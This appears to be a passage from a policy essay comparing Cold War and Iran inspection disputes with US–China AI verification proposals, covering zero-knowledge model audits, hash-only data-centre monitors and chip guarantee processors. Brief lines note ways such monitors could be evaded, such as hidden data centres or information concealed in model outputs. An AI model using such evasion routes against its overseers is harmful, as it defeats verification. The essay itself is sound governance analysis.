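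Iranian officials have also accused the IAEA of bias. In November 2026 Foreign Ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei complained that the agency had acknowledged the disruption caused by the attacks without naming "military aggression" as its main cause, Xinhua reported. He called its reports one-sided and said cooperation would not improve while this situation lasted. Iran's envoy to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible for the loss of monitoring was blaming the victim, according to Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Two months earlier, Iran had called normal inspections under attack "materially impracticable" (Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression*, 2026).

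The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). He has the stronger legal argument, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards on all of Iran's peaceful nuclear material, and Baghaei himself said that Iran would keep its commitments under the treaty while it remained a member. Iran's practical argument holds for a site under bombardment, but it does not justify refusing indefinitely to account for the uranium.

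A compromise is harder because of which governments are demanding inspections. On November 19 the United States joined Britain, France and Germany in accusing Iran of "stonewalling" and pressing it to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The United States had done some of the bombing, so an Iranian official could reasonably worry that Washington would use a new inspection report to see what its bombs had missed, even if every inspector behaved perfectly.

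In a confidential report that month, which Reuters saw, the agency said it was concerned that it lacked information about Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. It had also been unable to visit an enrichment plant in Isfahan province that Iran declared in 2025. In December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency had no inspectors in the country and that Iran's Supreme Leader had not authorised talks, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). The longer inspectors are absent, the harder it will be for Iran to prove what happened to its uranium, much as Iraq struggled to prove that it had destroyed weapons without inspectors present.

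## What the cases have in common: sincere fear, tactic or true charge

An Iranian official may sincerely fear that an inspector's report will guide the next air raid and also find that fear useful. Many accusers since 1946 have been in a similar position. A government can believe its accusation, use it to get something else, or do both, and in each case the accusation may be true or false.

### The cases side by side

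| Proposal and mechanism | Proposer | Accuser | Charge | How far true | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, 2025: location verification | US lawmakers | Chinese regulators and state media | Espionage, remote control | True of tracking; no public proof of a backdoor | Not law by December 4, 2026 |
| Tests of Chinese models and distillation advisory, 2025–26 | US agencies | Chinese ministries | Freezing a lead, unequal rules | Partly; officials used the findings to promote American AI | Tests continued; civilian agencies had to remove DeepSeek |
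| AI Diffusion rule, 2025: licensing | Biden administration | China, EU officials | Unequal rules | Largely true | Trump administration rescinded it |
| Order on Anthropic's models, 2026: licensing | US Commerce Department | Chinese academics, other foreign critics | Unequal rules | True on its face | Lifted after 18 days |
| Pacing, 2026: limits on AI progress | Dario Amodei | Global Times | Freezing a lead, exclusion from rule-making | True of the lead, partly true of exclusion | No joint slowdown |
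| UN panel and dialogue on AI, 2025 | UN General Assembly | United States | Freezing a lead, plus "centralized control" | False of control | Both went ahead |
| Biological weapons protocol, 2001: visits | Group of member states | United States | Espionage | Plausible, though hosts could cover up secrets | Talks collapsed |
| Baruch Plan, 1946: international ownership and inspection | United States | Soviet Union | Freezing a lead, espionage | Partly true | Failed |
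| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968: safeguards | United States, Soviet Union | India, West Germany, Japan | Unequal rules, industrial espionage | True of the rules | About 190 members, without India |
| Open Skies, 1955: flights | United States | Soviet Union | Espionage | Largely true | Rejected; a stricter version followed in 1992 |
| Test ban, 1958–63: on-site inspection | United States, Britain | Soviet Union | Espionage | Weak against a few visits | Treaty without inspectors |
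| INF Treaty, 1987: on-site inspection | United States | Soviet Union, then American officials | Espionage | True of "anywhere, anytime" visits | Inspection of listed sites only |
| UNSCOM in Iraq, 1991–98 | UN Security Council | Iraq | Espionage | Partly true by the late 1990s | Inspectors left; UNMOVIC replaced them |
| IAEA in Iran, since 2025 | IAEA, Western governments | Iran | Espionage, implied | No public evidence of a leak | No inspectors in December 2026 |

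Whether a charge was true did little to predict the outcome. India was right that the Non-Proliferation Treaty divided countries into two classes, but nearly every other country joined anyway. The Soviet charge was weak when the proposals were for only three or seven test ban inspections a year, yet the Soviet Union got a treaty without any inspections.

Whether the accuser could refuse a proposal mattered more than whether its charge was sincere, tactical or true. Moscow could keep inspectors off its territory, as Iran does now, and Washington could block the biological weapons protocol by withdrawing its support. Beijing cannot block most of the American measures of 2025 and 2026, because Congress can pass a chip law and CAISI can test a downloaded model without China's consent. Washington dropped the Diffusion rule because a new president disliked it.

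### Secrets and leads

The accusers were protecting different interests. The Soviet Union in 1955, Iraq in the 1990s and the United States in 2001 had secrets that inspectors might expose. India in 1968 and China in 2026 were behind their rivals, and the proposed limits would have kept them behind. The Soviet Union in 1946 was also behind, and it had secrets to protect as well.

An inspector who detected every violation and revealed nothing else would have met most Soviet objections to visits under the INF Treaty. But India would still have rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it objected to letting only some countries keep the bomb, and Beijing would still object to Amodei's plan to widen America's lead.

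A proposal that protects one country's lead may also make the world safer. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, names disarmament, stability and advantage as three purposes of arms control. He finds that policymakers have usually pursued several at once, as the Nixon administration did in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, argues that the Reagan and Bush administrations spoke of "strategic stability" while using arms talks to shift the nuclear balance in America's favour. If so, a Soviet official who accused them of seeking superiority would have been right. Moscow still signed the 1991 START treaty, which cut both countries' long-range nuclear forces.

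So even a true charge of seeking advantage is not enough reason to reject a proposal. The accusing government also has to ask how it would fare without an agreement. Countries outside the talks may have a stronger complaint. *What History Can Teach*, an earlier essay by Cameron (2020), argues that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. India's complaint was similar.

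### How much monitoring an agreement can bear

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) presents a formal theory of the fear of exposing secrets. Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals so rarely agree to limits, given that arms races are expensive and inspectors could catch cheats.

In their model, one state might build weapons and another wants to stop it. The second state can attack, build up its own forces or offer better terms in return for restraint. The first can stay closed, leaving its rival to rely on spies and satellites, or open itself to monitoring. A deal then has to meet two requirements:

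- Transparency: the chance of detecting a violation must be high enough to make cheating a bad bet.
- Security: the monitoring state must not learn so much that it would do better to break the deal and use what it knows.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the requirements can conflict. Let p be the chance that monitors catch a violation. Suppose a cheat gains 30 if it escapes detection and loses 20 if it does not. It will comply if

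20 × p ≥ 30 × (1 − p), so p ≥ 60%.

Now suppose that keeping the deal is worth 40 to the monitoring state. Better access also teaches it military secrets, which would be worth 50 × p if it broke the deal and attacked. It will keep its word if

50 × p ≤ 40, so p ≤ 80%.

Any monitoring that catches between 60% and 80% of violations will satisfy both sides. But if the inspected sites hold more valuable secrets, worth 100 × p, the maximum falls to 40%. The minimum is still 60%, so no level of monitoring satisfies both sides, even though both would prefer a deal to an arms race.

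Coe and Vaynman test the theory on the Cold War, Iraq and the years between the world wars. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s capped large warships without any inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. The great powers failed to agree on similar limits for armies and air forces, since a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Checking such limits would have required inspectors, and Britain did not want anyone to see how few military supplies it had, which the head of its navy ministry called the "bareness of the cupboard". Khrushchev had the same reason to dislike photographs of his bomber bases.

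The INF talks fit the theory too. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet political leaders came to believe that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing but not dangerous to reveal. American negotiators meanwhile gave up broad searches in favour of a sensor at one factory.

The theory is less convincing about Iraq. Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without the danger to Saddam Hussein's regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. But they accept that he planned to restart his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, which would have been a reason to resist permanent monitoring. The model also assumes that each side knows what the other stands to gain and lose, but American officials mostly did not realise how dangerous inspections looked to Saddam, and took his obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

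In the model, a lead affects bargaining differently from a secret. If monitoring reveals nothing useful, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because the monitoring state can compensate its rival for not arming. A country that wants to freeze its lead therefore has to offer something in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered access to peaceful nuclear technology, which satisfied many countries but not India. Amodei's pacing plan included no obvious compensation.

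AI is hard to monitor because its civilian and military uses are difficult to separate. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both kinds of use, so what matters is how this affects the information an agreement needs. If inspectors cannot easily tell a weapon from its civilian counterpart, they have to look more closely, which raises the floor in the example above. If the technology is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, a close look exposes more, which lowers the ceiling.

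Limits on AI are hard to verify from a distance, and closer inspection could expose secrets. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they can't show what its chips are computing. An inspector who examined the programs might see the secrets of banks, hospitals and weapons designers that rent the same machines. Checking where the chips are would require much less access, but it would not reveal whether a developer was obeying a limit on how fast AI improves itself.

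### When the proposer's name changes the verdict

A second body of research suggests that people may distrust a proposal partly because of who made it. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation. In the best-known study, which Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, describes, researchers asked American pedestrians in 1986 about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. Everyone heard the same plan, but the researchers varied its supposed author:

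- Ronald Reagan: 90% thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States.
- Unnamed policy analysts: 80%.
- Mikhail Gorbachev: 44%.

The plan resembled one that Gorbachev had announced that January, which began by halving long-range weapons. The pedestrians who distrusted it may have been reasonable. A proposal's author is evidence about whom it benefits, especially to someone with no time to study the details, and Gorbachev's plan had mixed origins. His military had helped draft it, and the National Security Archive, an American research group, cites a former aide's view that by adopting it he "trapped" the military into supporting very deep cuts. But the plan was more than propaganda, because it led to the Reykjavik summit that October and helped put the two countries on course to cut their warheads from about 60,000 to about 8,000 by 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's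 *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*.

Later experiments found the effect in a conflict that participants knew first-hand. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, showed Israeli Jews a real Israeli peace plan. Those who thought Palestinians had written it rated it lower than those who thought it came from their own government. In another study, both Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed it came from the other side. Jewish "hawks", but not "doves", also thought a proposal attributed to Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people.

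News of an opponent's reaction may have a similar effect. *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession* describes an experiment in which Israeli Jews read a press report about an Israeli offer. They viewed the offer more favorably if the report said that the Palestinians had rejected it.

Malhotra and Ginges (2010), in *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements*, did not find this pattern. In 2006, their interviewers telephoned 450 Israelis about the Geneva Accords, an unofficial plan for two states. When asked to imagine recent polls showing that most Israelis supported the accords, 57% of respondents said they would vote for them, compared with 39% when the imagined polls showed that most Israelis opposed them. Palestinian opinion made no significant difference, with about 48% saying they would vote for the accords if most Palestinians supported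 them and 52% if most opposed them.

Respondents were somewhat more willing to vote for the accords when the imaginary polls showed the two peoples in agreement, even if both opposed the accords (55% versus 46%, a difference that could be due to chance). They seem to have reasoned that a deal only one side supported would not last. However, the polls barely changed what respondents believed about Palestinian opinion, and Malhotra and Ginges varied who supported the plan, not who had written it. Their result weakens the claim that people automatically oppose whatever an enemy likes, but it doesn't show how authorship affects support.

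None of these experiments involved AI, Chinese respondents or officials. A ministry has specialists who can read a proposal line by line, so the proposer's name should matter less to it than to a pedestrian. The effect is more likely among newspaper readers, who in September 2026 read about Amodei's plan under headlines about the Cold War.

### Chinese opinion since 2025

A fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, studied more than 60 mainland Chinese media sources on four Western essays about advanced AI. The fellow's article, AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, reports that the sources' summaries tended to present the dangers as urgent and credible. This suggests that Chinese readers do not reject Western warnings simply because of their origin. However, the sources had chosen to discuss the essays, so they don't show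 what the wider public thinks.

Many senior Chinese figures take the risks of AI seriously. The Carnegie Endowment judged in 2025 that the experts behind China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophes. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American organisation that campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI, chose the statements in that document to show that China might cooperate, so it had little reason to include discouraging ones.

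Other evidence also shows that the concern is not a high priority. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that humans might lose control of advanced AI, but gave the danger medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Chinese companies have also been slow to act. In Seoul in 2024, AI developers from several countries promised to publish safety plans for their most powerful models. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled its commitments by the following year, though compliance was patchy worldwide.

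In a 47-country KPMG survey cited by Lawfare, an American law and security site, 69% of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment, found that Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation, although Beijing is campaigning for global rules. Americans had no clear preference, while respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain favoured international regulation.

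These attitudes give Chinese people a reason to oppose a slowdown, whatever America's motives. Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, which is older, found that 43% of the students it polled at elite Chinese universities opposed a six-month worldwide pause, while 35% supported it. The idea came from a 2023 open letter, which did not propose keeping chips from China. A pacing plan that gave America no advantage might therefore still be unpopular in China, because many people there expect to gain from faster progress.

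### Signs of sincerity

Outsiders cannot read an official's mind, but four signs are useful:

- Officials say the same thing in private as in public.
- They resist most where the feared harm would be greatest, and less elsewhere.
- They offer another way to achieve the safety aim.
- They accept the proposal once somebody removes the feature they fear.

Each of these signs can mislead. The Soviet ambassador's private warning of 1946 may have been what his minister wanted to read, and Molotov's counter-offer that autumn was probably a refusal made to look more acceptable. The signs also do not show whether a charge is true, since a government can sincerely fear a plot that does not exist.

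Iraq shows most of these signs. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, report that captured recordings of Saddam's meetings include discussions of whether the inspectors' latest demand would endanger the regime. Almost all the obstruction took place at sensitive sites, such as his palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him. In February 1998 Iraq accepted a compromise under which diplomats accompanied inspectors to eight presidential sites. But it stopped inspections six months later, and in 2003 Saddam accused UNMOVIC of spying despite its reforms, so the last sign is weak. On balance the fear was sincere, although Iraq had also used the charge while hiding weapons material.

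The evidence of sincere fear is weaker for China's accusation that Americans could remotely shut down Nvidia's H20 chips. No private records are public. The complaints in state media and Beijing's later purchasing rules went well beyond backdoors, and regulators did not say publicly what proof would be enough. Beijing did not soften its opposition after the Chip Security Act's sponsors added their clause on kill switches.

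That last fact is weaker evidence than it seems, because the bill would still have helped enforce an embargo against China. But the signs together suggest that the specific claim about the H20 was largely tactical, even if Beijing's broader fear of depending on American chips was sincere.

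## Designing safety measures that withstand the charge

People who propose a safety measure usually can't tell whether a rival's accusation is sincere, but they can often remove the feature that makes it plausible. Engineers can do the most about charges of espionage and remote control, because these concern what a device or an inspector can learn and do. Charges of freezing a lead, unequal rules and exclusion need political remedies, because they concern who gains from a measure, who has to obey it and who wrote it.

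### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Inspecting nuclear warheads would pose an extreme form of the espionage problem, because the measurements needed to confirm that a warhead is real would also reveal its design. Researchers have therefore worked on information barriers, devices that measure something secret but show only an agreed answer, such as a green or red light. But the warhead's owner might rig the electronics to show green for a fake, and the inspector might rig them to store the measurements.

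Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested a way round this. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and they built a physical version with detectors that contain no electronics. It works like this:

1. The two sides agree on one warhead as a genuine reference, perhaps one that the inspector picks from a deployed missile.
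2. The owner privately prepares sets of detectors in which neutrons leave bubbles. Each detector starts with enough bubbles to complete the reference warhead's image. If the agreed total is 1,200 and the reference would add 700 at one position, the owner preloads 500.
3. The inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which warhead.
4. A neutron beam passes through each warhead onto its detectors. If the warhead matches the reference, every detector ends up with about 1,200 bubbles, as if nothing had stood in the beam.

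The inspector sees a flat image, which contains no information about the design. Suppose that a dishonest owner presents nine fakes beside the reference, with detectors prepared to suit the fakes, and that the test overlooks a mismatch 10% of the time. The owner escapes if the one honest set of detectors happens to land on the reference, or if the test fails:

1/10 + 9/10 × 10% = 19%.

Repeating the test lowers the figure. An owner who cheats also risks exposing their own secrets, because a mismatch leaves a visible pattern. So far the team has shown only that the method can distinguish arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes.

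Governments may also distrust each other's cryptography. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a system in which each country keeps its own warhead records and sends the other only hashes of them. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record but does not reveal its contents. The system combines an American hash standard with a Russian one, so it stays secure as long as either standard is sound. Zero-knowledge proofs then show that each recorded movement obeys the treaty. The project's team showed a prototype to the State Department in 2023. The cryptography cannot show that the records are true, but the paper argues that keeping false records of real nuclear weapons would be dangerous for their owner.

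### Proofs and monitors for AI

A model's weights are an AI company's closest equivalent to a warhead design, since anyone who copies them has the whole product. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights. The developer first sends the auditor a commitment, which fixes the weights without disclosing them. The auditor chooses the test questions only after receiving the commitment, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then runs the test and returns the score with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced it.

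The proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor could check it in under half a second. These times cover the main operations rather than a complete audit. Leading models are far larger, and if proof time grew in proportion to size, a model with a trillion weights would need nearly three hours.

With this method, a Chinese company could prove to an American evaluator that its model refuses to help with biological weapons, and an American company could do the same for a Chinese evaluator. But the proof covers only one finished model. It doesn't show how the company trained that model, or whether the company has a stronger, undeclared one. Proving every step of training is much harder. Liang and colleagues mention an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image-recognition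 network, and language models train for many thousands of steps.

A limit on the pace of AI would therefore require some way of monitoring data centres. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It hashes everything that passes and sends the foreign auditor nothing but the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later the auditor picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data in a secure facility that checks them against the declared work. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would find at least one with a probability of

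1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 96%.

A passive glass splitter copies the light in the outgoing fibre, so the operator can confirm, without trusting the auditor, that only hashes leave the building. *If you can't trust then verify* develops a similar idea, the "Glass Perimeter", in which each side processes its own copy of the signal on its own computers. Both schemes depend on guards and inspections to ensure that the data centre has no other connection. An operator could still hide some information in a model's ordinary answers.

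IFP, a Washington think tank, describes a more ambitious information barrier in a 2026 report on automated AI research. An AI system would read a company's confidential records, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then wipe its memory. This would cover far more than hashes can, but both governments would have to trust a model whose reasoning nobody can fully inspect.

### Chips that rivals build together

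Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose sealing a small "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case with each AI chip. The processor could reliably report how the owner had used the chip. To show that the processor contains no backdoor, governments could review an existing open design together or create a new one, with engineers from each side justifying every choice. Publishing a design may not be enough, because people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of hiding weaknesses in published encryption standards.

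If the two sides cannot work together, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and every output would have to match. Aarne and Petrie suggest that doubling the hardware might raise the overhead from, say, 5% of the chip's cost to 10%. In one version, the chip locks if the outputs differ, which would protect against a backdoor but let either side stop the chip by making its own processor produce a wrong output. A country worried about remote control would do better with a version that only reports the mismatch.

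Staff from each bloc would watch production, and testers would take apart a random sample, perhaps one device in a thousand. A saboteur who altered 1,000 devices would have a 63% chance of being caught, and altering 3,000 would raise the chance to 95%. Someone who altered only 50 would probably go undetected, but switching off 50 chips would barely affect a large data centre.

The guarantee processors would accept an update only if all the parties, or a large majority, had signed it with their cryptographic keys, so that neither government could rewrite the rules alone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) treats enforcement by the processors as optional, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, advise caution with any check that can also be used for enforcement. Many designers have been less cautious. Koopmanschap and Barten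 (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four include kill switches and seven include a register of chip locations. A Chinese official could cite these proposals when warning of remote control.

### What is ready and what it would cost

| Method | State of development | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors in data centres | Usable now | Much labour; inspectors may see secrets |
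| Staff interviews and protected whistleblowers | Usable with little preparation | Unclear how many violations they would reveal |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score | Prototype for models of up to 13 billion weights | About two minutes of computing for the largest model tested |
| Monitor that sends only hashes | Design with a software simulation | A small team for a few months to build a demonstration |
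| Guarantee processor from both blocs | Some components exist, but not the whole system | Perhaps 10% of the chip's cost |

The most discreet methods are the least ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, but Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to remain easy to evade until researchers make substantial progress. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reaches a similar judgment on current tools for checking that a data centre is only running models, not training them. According to IFP, barely 50 people in the world work on this technology. IFP estimates that a good cluster for building prototypes would cost tens of millions of dollars, and cites an estimate of $37–50 million for a small, highly secure data centre. A leading AI company spends far more than this, so the shortage of specialists may be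 the harder problem.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that a slowdown could start now, with American and Chinese inspectors working inside each other's AI companies, reading internal messages and code, and monitoring what the computers were doing. The article accepts that inspectors would learn trade secrets but argues that these leak anyway through hacking and staff who change jobs. That may be right about companies, but the plan itself would make the charge of espionage true, and a government that wanted to refuse could easily justify that to its public.

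*The Closing Window* (2026) describes switching chips off as a last resort for countries that don't trust any monitoring. A rival's inspectors would confirm that the hardware has no power. The inspectors would learn very little, but the owner would lose all the income from the chips.

Monitors and proofs at known sites would not reveal a data centre that a government had not declared, though a whistleblower or an interview might. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Intelligence agencies would have to look for those, so although an agreement could keep its own monitors from spying, the governments would still spy on each other.

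### Sharing the burden and the authorship

Whether a limit on computing power preserves one country's lead depends on how the limit is designed. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China. If both countries halved their use, the ratio would still be ten to one. If both accepted the same ceiling, and it was low enough for China to reach, America's extra chips would no longer let it train larger models.

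In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's R1 used about four times that much, so Chinese companies could clearly reach the limit. The researchers acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead, which makes it a good answer to Beijing's charge of domination but very hard to sell in Washington.

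A leading country could offer compensation, which Amodei's pacing plan lacked. Aarne and Petrie suggest sharing the best models in a form that other countries could run privately but not copy. They expect leading countries to prefer a narrower promise not to use AI to threaten other countries, for example by undermining those countries' nuclear deterrents. Trailing countries have reason to want more, because they may be too weak to bargain by the time someone invents an unforeseen weapon.

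Unequal rules are easier to fix. The proposer can accept the obligation first, as Johnson did in 1967 when he offered American civilian nuclear plants for inspection, although this is convincing only if the obligation is a real burden. Washington could put a hash monitor on a working American data centre and invite Chinese engineers to try to defeat it. The two sides could then install monitors at the same time, in one data centre each, then five, then all the large ones. If the monitors reveal little, this is safer than the exchanges Baruch and Gromyko argued about, because each side could unplug the equipment if the deal collapsed and would have learned almost nothing it could use.

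Rival governments could start designing safety measures together before they sign any treaty. IFP proposes a contest in which teams run small clusters of chips under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching another team cheating. It suggests that national AI institutes could enter. If China's did, its engineers would help decide which methods deserved trust. American and Soviet scientists set a precedent in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when they measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test site to compare ways of checking a treaty limit.

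Scher and colleagues would start with only the United States and China on the agreement's executive council. That is still very few countries, and India could fairly make the same complaint about it as it made about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. International staff would help if the organisation paid them itself, as UNMOVIC did, but so few people have the necessary skills that many of the staff would come from the American and Chinese companies under inspection.

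Mutually recognised tests would give other countries a role sooner. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States and China would both gain from sharing tests and safeguards. IFP wants the international network of safety institutes to work with China's counterpart on common methods. The institutes could start by testing whether models help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and leave out tests of political answers, on which American and Chinese regulators want opposite results. Each country can recognise the other's tests and still make the final decision itself. American and Chinese aviation regulators agreed in 2017 on procedures for using each other's certification work, yet China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States did in 2019 and kept it grounded for longer.

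### Safety talks and chip export controls

Safety advocates disagree about whether Washington should keep its chip export controls while it asks Beijing to cooperate. IFP makes the strongest case for keeping them. It credits the controls with most of America's advantage in computing power, which it thinks produces a lead of about eight months. It estimates that tighter controls and action against distillation could, at best, extend the lead to more than two years. American companies could then spend more time on safety without falling behind, and American diplomats would have something to bargain with. Because nobody can yet verify what a rival is doing with its chips, the controls also guard against cheating by limiting how many it has.

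The argument about leverage works only if the United States is prepared to trade its controls away, and none of IFP's 23 recommendations offers to relax a control in return for an agreement. IFP also wants Congress to write some of the restrictions into law, which would make them harder for a president to trade away. The leverage also shrinks as Chinese companies learn to make better chips, which would fall outside any American tracking rule.

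The order of events matters most to those who see the chip controls as proof of bad faith. Washington announced in 2022 that it wanted the largest possible lead and restricted chips to get it. It would now be asking China to accept limits on AI while those restrictions stayed in place. Worse, most safety mechanisms would make the restrictions more effective. For example, a Chinese official who agreed to a register of chips might be helping to tighten the restrictions on China's own companies.

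Defenders of the controls can reply that the controls also have a military purpose, and that China restricts rare earth exports for its own strategic reasons. If Washington lifted the controls before talks began, Beijing would get what it wanted most without accepting any limit, much as Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union. The two governments have still cooperated while the controls were in force, setting up their AI dialogue and incident channel in September 2026.

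That last point supports separating the two subjects only for modest measures. An incident channel can survive a trade dispute because it doesn't affect who is ahead. Chips largely determine how much a slowdown would change who is ahead, so negotiators who left them out would be avoiding the main issue. Baker and colleagues suggest how to include them. If inspectors could verify how a foreign buyer was using American chips, Washington might replace a ban on a whole country with permission for verified civilian use. China would get chips in exchange for openness. The technology is not ready, and the offer would satisfy only those American officials whose concern is military use, while those who want China to have less AI of any kind would still refuse.

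Until then, a smaller promise might help. A safety agreement could forbid governments from using its data to enforce export controls. Beijing might not believe the promise, so it would be better for the agreement not to collect data that could be used that way.

### A chip rule without a map or an off switch

The Chip Security Act is a good test of these ideas, because Chinese regulators and state media accused its supporters of both spying and remote control. Suppose that the United States and China wrote a replacement together, with the aim of keeping powerful chips away from buyers whom no government supervises. It might work like this:

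1. The rule covers advanced AI chips in every member country, including Nvidia's in Virginia and Huawei's in Guizhou. Manufacturers enter the serial numbers on an encrypted list for each country.
2. Each country hosts a few sealed boxes, built to a joint design, at places that foreign inspectors may visit. The boxes use signal delay to check whether the listed chips are inside the country. Their raw measurements never leave the box.
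3. Once a month the boxes jointly send out one answer, which is yes if at least 99% of the listed chips have replied from inside the country and no if they haven't. The 1% allows for repairs and breakdowns. The host copies the outgoing signal to confirm that nothing else leaves.
4. The circuit that signs a chip's replies has no connection to the parts that calculate or control power, and nothing in the chip's software depends on passing the check. Changing the circuit's program or the boxes' program requires keys from both governments.
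5. After a no, the host country has 30 days to find the missing chips or explain their absence. If it fails, a team that includes inspectors from third countries visits. The members may stop selling chips to a buyer who has diverted them, but nobody can switch off chips already sold.

| Charge | How far the new rule answers it |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Largely: other governments learn one yes or no a month and receive no map or list of users |
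| Remote control | Largely: engineers from both sides can examine the circuit and take apart random chips |
| Unequal rules | Yes for location checks, but not for the export controls themselves |
| Exclusion | Yes for China, but not for members who join after the text is final |
| Freezing a lead | No, as long as the United States refuses to sell China its best chips |

The last row matters most in Beijing. Even a yes-or-no answer would help Washington detect that chips had left Malaysia, so the rule would still support the embargo a little. To answer that charge, Washington would have to pair the rule with a promise to sell chips.

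American officials would give up a good deal of enforcement power. In a country with 100,000 chips, a smuggler could remove nearly 1,000 without changing the answer if all the others worked. Investigators could not tell from a "no" which buyer had lost the chips or where they had gone. Separate answers for each buyer would narrow the search, but foreign governments would then learn who owned chips. With a month between answers and another 30 days for explanations, smugglers would have time to set the chips up elsewhere, and nobody could disable them. The rule would not cover chips made before it took effect, and officials would not learn from it what any chip was computing.

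Washington would also have to let Chinese inspectors visit the boxes on American soil. In 1987 American officials dropped their own demand for inspections "anywhere, anytime" because they would have had to accept much broader visits than these in return. The visits here would cover only a few agreed sites, and would include a data centre only after an unexplained "no".

The rule would be weak but useful for the aim its drafters agreed on, because a large diversion would show up within weeks. It would be a poor substitute for the Chip Security Act as a way to enforce an embargo, and a senator who rejected it for that reason would show that he cared more about the embargo than about the agreed aim. A Chinese official who rejected it would need an objection other than backdoors.

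### Accusations that no design can stop

An accuser may keep alleging backdoors even after a government redesigns its proposal, much as Saddam Hussein kept accusing inspectors of spying after UNMOVIC's reforms. Chinese regulators who want companies to buy domestic chips would benefit from doubts about Nvidia's chips no matter what the company's engineers disclosed. On this view, the redesign gives up enforcement power without ending the accusation.

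The objection holds for determined accusers, but Malaysia, Brazil and other countries that buy technology from both powers will decide for themselves whether to allow location checks or recognise a test. A proposer can lose these countries' support by ignoring a charge that their own engineers find plausible.

Experts in the accuser's own country matter too, because officials ask them for advice, though their influence has limits. After the physicist Skobeltsyn's warning in 1946, Molotov offered inspectors, but Stalin kept building the bomb. The seismologists who worked in Kazakhstan forty years later were more successful, because Gorbachev already wanted an agreement. Chinese AI researchers might someday show that a hash monitor or a chip circuit is tolerable, if their government wanted a deal.

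Neither group has much reason to trust Washington's description of a design. The sponsors would have to publish the circuit plans and let laboratories in places such as Singapore and São Paulo take apart randomly chosen chips and publish whatever they found, including any flaw that Beijing could cite.
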